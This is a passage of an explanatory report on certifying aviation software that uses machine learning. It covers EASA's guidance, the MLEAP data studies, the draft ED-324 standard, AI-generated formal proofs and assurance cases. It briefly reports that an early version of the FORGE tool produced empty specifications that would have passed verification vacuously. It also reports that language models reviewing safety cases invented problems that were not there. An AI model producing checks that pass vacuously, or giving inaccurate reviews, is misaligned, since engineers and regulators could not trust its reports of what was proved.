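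Companies usually train networks on powerful computers and then simplify them to run on the aircraft, and this conversion can introduce errors. Suppose the trained network reports a runway whenever its score exceeds 0.5, and for one photograph the score is 0.502. If the aircraft's computer stores scores in steps of 1/128, it rounds this one to 0.5 and reports no runway. EASA wants companies to document every such change and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers cannot check this on a single piece of software or hardware and must test the model after integrating it. If the company later changes the aircraft's computer, it must analyse which parts of the evidence to redo.

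### How to judge the data and the model

These traces are fairly easy to keep, but it is much harder to decide whether 48,000 photographs are enough or whether a good test score will hold in service. EASA therefore commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project to find methods that companies could use. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out between May 2022 and May 2024 with €1.475 million from the European Union. They studied three tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and using the ACAS Xu algorithm to avoid collisions.

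The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024) defines two qualities that data should have. A data set is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain. It is representative if its main characteristics occur about as often as they do in real use. These aims can conflict. If the sun is low on 2% of approaches, a representative set of 10,000 photographs contains only about 200 with a low sun, and the network may need far more to learn that condition.

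The project found more than 80 methods for assessing completeness and representativeness and selected about 20 for testing. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP*, the project's summary, that all of them "remain fuzzy in the information they provide" and need expert analysis. The team had identified more than 15 factors that affect the two qualities, and no method could isolate even some of them. To compare what people had said in speech recordings, the team tried four ways of turning the recordings into numbers, but none captured meaning.

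The aircraft-damage data had a large gap. The training set had 3,659 photographs of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes, and the test set had 522 of dents and 3 of lightning strikes. Even if the network found the damage in all three lightning photographs, the formula used for reactor protection systems would show, with 99% confidence, only that it misses fewer than about 79% of lightning strikes. The team also used a common method of enlarging a data set, adding altered copies of existing photographs. The network's neurons responded in much the same pattern as before, and the team concluded that the network had not learned from the copies.

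Completeness is easier to establish for ACAS Xu, where the original algorithm supplies the expected answers, than for a runway detector.

Engineers judge generalisation partly with bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a model could perform on new data. A test set gives a simple bound. If the company draws *n* test photographs at random from real operating conditions, it can be 99% confident that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than √(4.6 ÷ 2*n*). For 10,000 photographs this is 1.5 percentage points, so a network with a measured error rate of 1% should have a rate of no more than 2.5% in service.

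EASA also wants developers to predict a bound and then check it against the test set. If they base the prediction on the network's errors on its training data, they have to allow for all the other networks that training could have produced. In a simple textbook version, 4.6 becomes 4.6 + 0.69*b*, where *b* is the number of bits needed to store the weights, and *n* is the number of training photographs. For 10,000 photographs and the seven-weight landing-gear network, at 8 bits per weight, the possible gap is 4.7 percentage points. For a network with a million weights, it is more than 1,600 points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

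Researchers have developed better bounds, and the project selected 13 for study. Galibert and colleagues found that bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for networks with many layers. They also warn that for some measures in use, a better value goes with worse generalisation. Every bound relies on assumptions about the data. If low sun is more common in service than in the test set, the 2.5% limit no longer holds.

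The project compared three ways to assess robustness. Engineers can measure performance on many altered inputs, try the system in realistic conditions, or prove mathematically that certain changes cannot affect the answer. Proofs are the strongest evidence, but most apply only to inputs close to one example. Engineers might prove that no small change in brightness would make the network miss the runway in one photograph, but they would need a new proof for the next photograph. Proofs that cover every possible input are feasible only for some models with few input variables. Galibert and colleagues recommend combining the three approaches.

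### EASA's proposals

EASA classifies AI by how much authority people hand over to it. At AI Level 1, the system assists a person. At Level 2, it can decide and act under human oversight, and at Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from software levels A to E. The first version of EASA's guidance, a concept paper published in December 2021, covered Level 1. Issue 2, published in March 2024, added Level 2.

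The concept paper is not law, but EASA took a step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025 by publishing NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. According to EASA, the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal applies to AI Levels 1 and 2 and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal includes supervised learning, where people label the examples, and unsupervised learning, where they do not.

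Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them six months later. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, but had not issued it by September.

EASA published a proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal adds AI Level 3, symbolic AI (which reasons from written knowledge) and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) (EASA, 2026). Reinforcement learning complicates tracing to data because the model generates much of its own experience as it learns. A company would need to trace the model's behaviour to the training scenarios and the scoring rule instead of to a fixed set of labelled photographs.

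mefby describes another change in the proposed issue. If an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the assurance level it requires by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This could matter a great deal for trained models, because the guidance has so far stopped below level B.

### The draft industry standard

The joint committee, formed in 2019, is writing a standard that companies could use to show compliance, much as they use DO-178C for ordinary software. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. In 2021, the committee published a statement of concerns about existing standards. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared the committee's list of learning assurance objectives with existing standards and guidelines, only three of which covered more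 than half the list.

The draft groups one or more models with the data processing they need into a "machine learning constituent", which developers treat as a single unit. They write requirements for the unit, manage its data, and train and verify the model. Then they implement it under the unchanged DO-178C. This extra layer lets the company justify the model before programmers turn it into software. Dmitriev's earlier approach, which treated the network as low-level requirements, worked only at level D.

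The August 2025 draft covered only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. It also excluded any function that the safety assessment places above design assurance level C, which corresponds to software level C. The landing-gear camera would qualify if a missing warning counted as major, but not if it counted as hazardous.

Agreement has taken longer than the committee expected. SAE members submitted about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025, and the committee was aiming at the time to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Reports with worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning were due in mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA had worried the standard might not be ready in time to support the agency's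 rules.

The US regulator, the FAA, has proceeded case by case. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, proposed a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, to replace an algorithm that needed more computing power. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA agreed on a method for showing compliance. The function was level D and a pilot made every decision, so the case shows that a regulator will accept this kind of evidence for a low-risk function.

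The car industry already has a published counterpart, ISO/PAS 8800, which ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists alongside the aviation draft, ED-324. ISO issued it in 2024 as a publicly available specification, a provisional document that can later become a full standard. It adapts the existing car safety standards to AI and gives guidance on safety requirements, data sets, testing, and the monitoring of vehicles in use. In both documents, data is part of the safety evidence. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the manufacturer combines its evidence in an assurance argument, whereas ED-324 sets objectives that vary with the assurance level.

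### Could a complete trace miss unintended behaviour?

The runway detector could pass every check in the table and still mark a motorway as the runway. Suppose every listed condition has photographs, every photograph has a label, and every requirement has passed its tests. The company listed light, weather, surface and distance, but nobody thought of straight motorways that run beside airports, and none appears in the photographs.

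A backward trace exposed the mute switch, but tracing a network's weights backward leads to the whole training set, so no part of the network stands out as unexplained. With such a trace, a reviewer can find photographs that serve no requirement but cannot tell whether the network has learned behaviour that no requirement calls for.

Training data also does not fully determine a network's behaviour. If the company trains the network twice on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights, it may get two networks with the same test score that respond differently to a motorway. Recording the starting weights lets the company reproduce the network it chose, but does not show that it chose the safer one.

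The traces are more useful after something goes wrong. Engineers could search the photographs for motorways, find none, and identify which aircraft carry the faulty version. They could then collect photographs of motorways and train a new network.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report a related FAA concern that the draft of ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed system. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for the model's precision, expected error, level of confidence and sensitivity to small changes in input. It also wants them to define how the model behaves inside and outside its operational design domain, and to show that the data covers the valid inputs. Learning assurance includes tests of the deployed model, so the disagreement is mainly about how much weight to give those tests.

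Supporters of learning assurance reply that they never promised to prove the absence of unintended behaviour. The definition of learning assurance requires adequate confidence, and mefby reports that EASA openly accepts that nobody can verify everything a learned system might do. EASA aims to limit the uncertainty and manage what remains. The committee that wrote DO-178C likewise claimed only that structural coverage increases confidence.

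The committee's slides list several ways to limit the risk. The model cannot change in service, its function cannot exceed level C, and engineers derive its performance and data requirements from the needs of the whole system. The system must also tolerate the errors that remain. In the runway example, the system could compare the network's output with the aircraft's position on a map and blank the display when the two do not match. EASA also wants companies to record data in service so that they can monitor how the model performs.

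This reply is reasonable for functions that can fail occasionally without disaster. The comparison with structural coverage is weaker, because a coverage report identifies code that no test has run, and a trace to data doesn't reveal any comparable gap. Most of the confidence in a trained model must come from testing the deployed version on independent data. The traces support those tests by showing that the company tested the right model under every condition it had listed. But testing alone cannot practically demonstrate the failure rates required for functions whose failure would be catastrophic. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B.

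## The view that machine-checked proof can replace much of the review

Tests check a program only on the inputs tried, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Some engineers therefore want AI to supply each program with a proof that it meets its specification. A small trusted program, the proof checker, then checks each step of the proof. If every step is valid, nobody has to read the code, and it matters much less who wrote it.

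Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A language model may write nonsense, but a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A second language model reviewing the work may misread a sentence the same way the first did, but a proof checker avoids this problem because it only applies fixed rules of logic.

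### Proving the landing-gear warning

Before anyone can prove anything, engineers have to write the specification in a language with an exact meaning. They often write it as a contract. The precondition states what must be true before a piece of code runs, and the postcondition states what must be true afterwards. A contract for the landing-gear warning might be:

```
requires  altimeter_valid
ensures   warning == (airborne && altimeter_ft < 500 && !gear_down)
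```

The symbol `==` means "equals", so the second line requires the horn to sound when all three conditions hold and to be silent otherwise. It covers both H1 and H2.

A prover then looks for values that satisfy the precondition but break the postcondition. In the original five-line program, the horn always ends up off if the mute switch is on. If the switch is off, the horn sounds when all three conditions hold and otherwise stays as it was. The prover finds two kinds of failure:

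- The horn is sounding, the mute switch is off and the gear comes down. The program leaves the horn on, but the contract requires silence.
- The aircraft is airborne at 400 feet with its gear up and the mute switch on. The program silences the horn, but the contract requires it to sound.

These are the missing code for L3 and the mute switch, and nobody had to think of a test for either. If the programmer keeps line 1 and replaces the rest with the single line that recalculates the warning each time, the prover finds no failure. Line 1 makes the stored height equal to the altimeter reading, so the program and the contract agree for every height and combination of conditions. Darlington's teams made the same kind of comparison by hand.

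The prover also checks the precondition at every call to this code. IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) give an example in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for proof. A procedure replaces one character in a text, and its precondition is that the chosen position lies within the text. With a five-letter text, the prover accepts a call for position 2 and flags a call for position 10. In the landing-gear software, it would flag any call that might happen while the altimeter signal is invalid. The team would then have to decide what the horn should do in that case, which is the decision it made in L4.

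Proving that a program meets a weak contract shows little. If the postcondition required only that the horn sound when all three conditions hold, a program that sounded it for the whole flight would pass.

### What DO-333 lets a proof replace

RTCA and EUROCAE issued DO-333, the formal methods supplement, together with DO-178C in 2011. It lets developers use proof, and other methods that cover every case, in place of some reviews and tests:

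| What the developer must show | Under DO-333 |
|---|---|
| Source code complies with low-level requirements | a proof can replace the review |
| Low-level requirements comply with high-level ones | a proof can replace the review if the team has written both in a formal language |
| The executable meets its low-level requirements | a proof about the source code can replace tests if the developer shows that compiling preserves the proved properties |
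| Tests reached all the code | the developer can instead show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the requirements are complete, and that the code has no unintended data flow or extraneous parts |
| Requirements, code and verification trace to one another | still required |
| Derived requirements go to the safety assessment | still required |
| The software works on the aircraft's computer | tests still required |

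DO-333 also requires developers to show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and to justify every assumption. It further requires a check that the formal version of a requirement means the same as the original.

NVIDIA uses proof in a similar way for car software. According to NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262*, when engineers write both a unit's requirements and its code in SPARK, the prover establishes that the two are consistent. Proof therefore replaces a reviewer's comparison of the code with its low-level requirements. NVIDIA's *Traceability Model* still includes links from those requirements to the higher-level requirements and safety analyses that led to them.

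A team that replaces tests with a proof also needs to qualify the prover. The small checker Kleppmann describes is found in systems such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, which check a complete proof step by step. SPARK's automatic provers are larger programs, many of them from third parties. AdaCore's *SPARK Architecture, Quality Assurance and Maturity* describes a list of known soundness bugs, each with a way to check whether it might affect a project.

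### How much proof used to cost

The usual example of how much work proof takes is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's essay, reports 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At 1,800 working hours a year, the work took about four hours per line of code, less than half the nine hours that Darlington's tables took.

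The original proof in *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) also assumed, among other things, that the compiler, the hardware and the kernel's short passages of assembly code were correct.

Proofs also need maintenance. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a SPARK program for copying memory that had been proved seven years earlier. Nobody had changed the code, but the proof failed with the latest version of the prover because the prover's search method had changed. Ochem estimated that fixing it would take several days, and kept putting it off.

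### How AI has changed the cost

Language models were poor at proving programs correct until recently. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite two benchmarks. In one, models produced a fully verified Lean program for about one of 161 problems. In the other, their success rate fell by 92% when a proof had to combine several functions. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at the verification company Galois was surprised by how many complex proof steps an AI agent could complete, but still had to act as its "project manager".

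Results from 2026 have made those figures out of date. In the spring, Ochem, AdaCore's chief product officer, gave the broken SPARK proof to an AI agent, which repaired it in about an hour after a few hints. This was a favourable case, because the code was already correct and contained notes explaining why. In another trial, AdaCore asked an agent to translate part of a drone control system from C++ into SPARK and then prove it. The translation worked, but the automatic proof did not get "very far".

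AdaCore now sells GNAT Foundry, a product based on this approach that combines AI code generation with SPARK proof and requirements tracing. In *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, from November 2026, AdaCore promises that the product "proves every line". That could mean several things, since SPARK can prove that a line never divides by zero without proving that it meets a requirement.

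Researchers have gone much further with Rocq and Lean. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof of xv6, a small operating-system kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly, not far short of seL4. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 per line of code, which is ten times the ratio for seL4. The researchers did not have to inspect the proof because Rocq had checked it. The proof covers the compiled kernel, so they did not have to trust a compiler either. Experts still had to design the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

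In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, again in their compiled form. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A month later, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) announced that Google DeepMind's agents had proved the core protections of the messaging app Signal down to individual machine instructions.

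A proof about source code is useful for certification only if the compiler preserves the properties that were proved. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that it preserves them. According to *CompCert4Lean* (2026), a team using parallel coding agents moved CompCert and its proof from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The team had a finished proof to follow, which made the work easier than proving a new compiler correct.

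Agents have also checked some of the longest proofs in mathematics. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In October 2026, Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, took 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

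The length of a proof is therefore no longer much of an obstacle. But mathematicians agreed long ago on what Fermat's theorem states, and it fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Each new program needs a new specification, which may depend on how a processor, a sensor or a pilot behaves. The mathematicians also knew that their theorems were true and had a human proof as a guide, whereas a new program may be wrong and its requirements may change.

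### FORGE: using failed proofs to correct the code

Those software projects began with code people had already written. FORGE, which Wei and colleagues released in June 2026, has a language model write new code and uses failed proofs to correct it.

The language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes Java from a numbered list of requirements and records which requirement each part implements. A tool checks these links in both directions. Other tools then convert the Java into formal models and pass them to three verifiers. The first checks each change of operating mode against a contract, the second looks for states in which the program would get stuck or loop forever, and the third proves general properties of the whole formal model. Each failure becomes an instruction for the next draft.

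Wei and colleagues tested FORGE on three robot controllers that other people had designed. They compared it with two cut-down versions, one in which the model got a single attempt and another in which it received errors from the compiler and the conversion tools but not from the verifiers.

| | Ground robot | Underwater vehicle | Chemical detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
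| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |
| Verified with full feedback | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Drafts needed | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Verified after a single attempt | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Verified without the verifiers' feedback | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The feedback clearly helped the model satisfy the verifiers, but it is less clear how much safer it made the controllers. When the model had only one attempt, every program it wrote for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word, and every program for the chemical detector failed to compile, but neither fault would have endangered anyone.

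A bigger limitation is that FORGE derives its contracts from the Java code rather than the requirements. If the model had written "below 50 feet" instead of "below 500 feet", the contract would apparently have had the same mistake and the proof would have succeeded. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their trace links can reveal missing code but not incorrect code. They also have not shown that the formal models always mean the same as the Java code. They describe the results as material for an engineer to review, "not evidence to be trusted unexamined".

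### Proofs about trained models

Engineers can prove things about a neural network too, if they can state the property in terms of its inputs and outputs. The seven-weight landing-gear network takes the brightness of a patch, *p*, and of the background, *b*. It answers "down" if

max(0, *b* − *p*) − max(0, *p* − *b*) > 0.2

Suppose the team wants to prove that the network never outputs "down" when the patch is at least as bright as the background. For every such photograph, *b* − *p* is zero or negative, so the first term is 0. The second term is subtracted and cannot be negative, so the total is at most 0, which is below 0.2.

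Larger networks are harder to verify because each neuron either passes on its total or outputs zero. Two neurons give at most four cases, but 300 give up to 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to rule out most cases without examining them. They applied it to 45 networks that approximate ACAS Xu, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. They proved that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a range of distances and speeds, the 42 networks to which this rule applied never prefer the advice "clear of conflict". They also found an input for which one network broke another expected rule.

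Verifiers have since handled some image networks with millions of weights, but mostly for small changes to one photograph at a time.

Nobody can yet prove that a network recognises runways, because nobody has a formal specification of what counts as a runway in an image. ACAS Xu's inputs are physical quantities, so "straight ahead and approaching" translates directly into numbers. The runway detector's inputs are pixels, and engineers train a network because they have no exact rule for which images show a runway. The landing-gear proof has the same limitation. It holds for every brightness, but the network still mistakes an oil stain for a wheel, because the proved property does not define what counts as a wheel.

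Proof is more useful for the code around a trained model. In the version with both a camera and a switch, a prover can show that the horn sounds whenever the aircraft is airborne below 500 feet and the switch reports that the gear is not down. The proof covers both possible answers from the camera, so it holds however badly the network performs.

### Who checks the specification?

The main objection to relying on proof is that people still have to review the specification. Suppose the team adds L4 to the contract, so that the stored height must keep its last valid value while the altimeter signal is invalid. The precondition is no longer necessary, and the postcondition now refers to the stored height. A prover can confirm that the corrected program satisfies this contract for every input, but the danger in L4 remains. If the altimeter fails at 800 feet, the horn stays silent for the rest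 of the descent.

The proofs of the 123 libraries have a similar gap. Each library already had a small program that tested it with random inputs, and the specification, which software generated automatically, was that this program never crashes. The method exposed hundreds of bugs, but as *Pre-QED* (2026) shows, such a proof covers only one way of using the library and can hold even if the library still has bugs. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the Signal proof also covers only a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library.

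A specification can even be empty, meaning that any program satisfies it. An early version of FORGE generated some conditions like this. Wei and colleagues noticed that the first draft would have counted as an immediate success, so they wrote stronger conditions and added a check for empty ones.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, accept in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that AI-written proofs find real bugs. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions.

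Supporters of proof can reply that this work was always necessary. Under DO-178C, people already review both the requirements and the code, and proof could replace much of the code review. L4 would be just as dangerous if one person had written the code and another had reviewed it.

Supporters of this view can also argue that a specification is shorter than the code and its proof, but how much shorter varies. For seL4, the top-level specification had about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code. For Signal, AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026) puts the human-written part at 26,000 lines. For the landing-gear warning, the contract is as long as the line of code that satisfies it, so a reviewer gains little by reading the contract instead of the code, except that the contract would stay the same if an AI rewrote the program every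 week.

A better reply is that engineers can test a specification before relying on it. Ochem notes that SPARK contracts can also run as checks during testing, which may reveal that an assumption doesn't hold in practice. Engineers can also use a prover to check whether the contract implies the requirement above it. S1 concerns the aircraft's actual height, and the contract concerns the stored height. If the team models both heights and the possibility that the altimeter fails, the prover will find the dangerous case, in which the stored height is 800 feet and the actual height is 300. But someone has to know that altimeters can fail and include this in the model.

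Language models can help to write specifications too, though this brings back the problem of a single author. A model that takes "height" to mean height above sea level could put the same mistake in the contract and the code, and the proof would still succeed. Someone who understands the aircraft has to read the contract to catch the mistake, but few safety engineers are used to reading formal logic. Darlington's tables avoided this problem because plant specialists could follow them. FORGE instead hides the formal models from developers, which makes the tool easier to use, but developers may not know what it has proved.

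## The view that an explicit safety argument should replace fixed objectives

Even with a perfect proof that a program meets its specification, someone must still explain why meeting the specification makes the aircraft safe. Some engineers would base approval on that explanation. Under DO-178C, a company shows that it has met a list of objectives. These engineers would have it write an assurance case instead, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case.

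Rushby (2015) argues in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that guidelines such as DO-178C record what worked on earlier systems and may not anticipate the hazards of new ones. A company that proposes another method has to explain why that method would satisfy the objectives, which is difficult because DO-178C mostly doesn't explain why its own methods do. Rushby thinks the committee that wrote DO-178C must have had an argument in mind, though it never wrote one out. That argument concerned software written from requirements. If companies stated their arguments explicitly, they could keep the same claim when the technology changed and look for new evidence to support it.

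### A safety case for the landing-gear warning

An assurance case starts from one main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each of them. For the landing-gear software, the main claim might be that the warning is acceptably safe on this aircraft. Three claims could support it:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover every situation in which pilots need the warning | safety assessment, review by pilots | if the altimeter fails at 800 feet, L4 keeps the horn silent |
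| The software meets the requirements | reviews, traces, tests T1 to T7 | the tests ran on an office computer, not the aircraft's |
| Nothing else in the software can cause harm | backward trace, structural coverage | the compiler may have added code that nobody examined |

The argument is the reasoning that connects these claims to the main one: if the requirements are complete, and the software meets them and does nothing harmful beyond them, then the warning is safe. The case also has assumptions, which the team states but does not argue for. For example, the team might assume that the aircraft's sensors correctly report whether it is airborne.

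Engineers call the counter-arguments "defeaters". The altimeter failure shows that a claim is false, so the team has to change the design or the requirements. Running the tests on an office computer weakens the evidence but does not show that the software is faulty, and the team could answer this defeater by repeating the tests on the aircraft's computer.

If the team adds the camera network, the three claims stay the same. Test photographs can help support the claim that the software meets its requirements, but the backward trace no longer shows that nothing else can cause harm. Unless the team finds other evidence, such as a proof about the old switch acting as a guard, the case has a gap that an assessor can see.

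### The argument hidden in DO-178C

Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument implicit in DO-178C as an assurance case. They used the standard's own wording where they could and did not guess at reasons it left out. They also separated the main argument, about whether the software does what it should, from the confidence argument, about how far to believe the evidence for that.

In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway gives an early classification of the objectives. The "context" category covers objectives that only provide background, such as defining the activities in a plan.

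| Level | Objectives | Main argument | Confidence argument | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 21 | 36 | 14 |
| B | 69 | 20 | 35 | 14 |
| C | 63 | 18 | 31 | 14 |
| D | 26 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

In the final version, the trace from high-level requirements to system requirements is part of the main argument. Everything about low-level requirements and source code, including the traces between them, supports confidence, as does structural coverage. Holloway's reason is that a program can be correct even if its tests missed some statements, but people then have less reason to believe it is.

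Holloway and Graydon first put low-level requirements in the main argument. After further thought, they moved the requirements out, and several DO-178C experts agreed with the change, but other analysts might decide differently.

If this view is right, tracing every line of code is one way to gain confidence, and other evidence might replace it. That evidence would still have to help rule out unintended functions. A proof can sometimes do this for ordinary code, but not yet for a large trained model.

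In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway examines why the committee chose its coverage measures. The committee merely "deemed" statement coverage satisfactory for level C. It gave more explanation for MC/DC, which was a compromise between wanting tests to explore all the logic in level A software and the impracticality of testing every combination. Three aircraft programmes had already used a similar approach, borrowed from hardware testing. The choice of MC/DC therefore came from experience with ordinary logic, which gives little reason to expect a version for neurons to work.

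Besides DO-178C's reliance on a separate safety assessment and good system requirements, the reconstruction exposed some less well-known assumptions. Developers must show that their requirements are "accurate", but DO-178C does not define the word. Under the standard, the documents that serve as evidence should also be complete, yet no objective directly requires a company to show that its high-level or low-level requirements are complete.

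Holloway and Graydon found the overall argument reasonable but could not judge most of its parts in the abstract. Whether a set of reviews is enough depends on the product and on what the reviews contain. They also concluded that regulators could probably base an approval method entirely on explicit arguments.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA was already exploring such a method. In December 2015 it held a workshop that led to three "Overarching Properties". A product that has all three should be fit for approval, whatever method its developers used. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them in detail. In plain terms they are:

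- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do correctly and completely records what people need from it, including what the safety assessment calls for.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the description calls for under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

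The three faults in the landing-gear example each violate a different property. L4 violates intent, because the description leaves pilots without a warning when the altimeter fails. The missing code for L3 violates correctness, and the mute switch violates innocuity.

Innocuity is more lenient than DO-178C about code with no matching requirement, since developers may keep it if they can show that it does not undermine the safety assessment. Holloway explains that companies often reuse components with functions that the new product does not need. A leftover routine that counts how often the horn has sounded might be acceptable, but the mute switch would not be.

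Developers would still have to find the unrequired code before judging it, so they would need a backward trace or something like it. Innocuity is therefore easy to state for a trained model, but that does not make it easier to demonstrate.

The properties also do not require low-level requirements. A company that uses intermediate steps between the description and the product must define how it will show that each step is correct, and then do so. In principle, a company could go straight from the description to the product, which would suit a neural network, but Holloway thought nobody could yet show correctness this way except in unrealistically simple cases.

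The FAA presented the properties publicly in September 2016, and Holloway described the reactions as ranging from "madder than a wet hen" to "ready and rarin' to go". *Overarching Properties*, a page by the consultancy Patmos, lists the main concerns: training, consistency, oversight, acceptance by other authorities and whether the method would save money.

The working group then spent two years looking for criteria assessors could use to decide whether a product has the properties. In 2018 a European research project tried the criteria in case studies and found them deficient. The group turned to explicit arguments instead. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a guide to writing and judging these arguments.

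Holloway presented the properties as an optional route alongside DO-178C and stressed that the 2019 document was not official guidance. A later NASA paper, *From Skepticism to Understanding*, reports that the properties are "gaining recognition" but that misconceptions, such as the belief that they are too abstract to be practical, may hold back wider use.

That complaint has some force. Holloway reports that supporters had challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three properties but should not fly, and nobody had. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the properties are so broad that almost any safety problem counts as a failure of one of them. The hard part is showing that a real product has them, and Holloway admitted that it was too soon to know whether arguments could do this in practice.

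### Can assessors tell a good argument from a bad one?

An argument can persuade people without being sound. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is a well-known example. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The official review found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

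Rushby, who supports assurance cases, names confirmation bias as one of their two main problems. People look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and someone writing a safety case has a conclusion to defend. The other problem is that engineers have no agreed way to assess an argument that falls short of proof. Small doubts can add up. If a claim depends on 20 others, each independently 99% likely to be true, there is only an 82% chance that all 20 are true. Rushby is fairly optimistic about using probabilities this way, but Holloway and Graydon avoided them because they would have had to guess the numbers.

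Fixed objectives are easier to audit than an assurance case. An assessor can ask for the evidence for each objective on the list, and two companies with similar products face the same list. With an assurance case, the company chooses the claims as well as the evidence, so the assessor also has to notice anything the company has left out.

Safety cases can also be very long. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, cite an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers usually know the system less well than its developers, and with so much material to read, they may check the presentation instead of the reasoning.

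Supporters can answer that assessors already differ under DO-178C. Applicants report that some demand much more than others, and Holloway and Graydon suspect this is partly because the standard doesn't give its reasons, so each assessor has to supply them. Written reasons would at least give applicants and assessors something definite to disagree about. But this would help only if assessors could spot bad reasons, and good measurements of how many flaws human reviewers find are scarce. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known even about whether the existing standards work.

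Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help review assurance cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, used the rules to write prompts, and gave four models cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models found and described some real problems, but also invented others and made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the models' reviews.

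All four models are now outdated, and current ones would probably do better. The study also scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. These scores do not measure the share of flaws a model missed, which a regulator would most need to know.

### Safety arguments about AI models

Some AI developers have begun to publish explicit safety arguments for their own models. These models have no complete list of requirements that a reviewer could trace to their weights, so the reviewer has to rely more on the argument.

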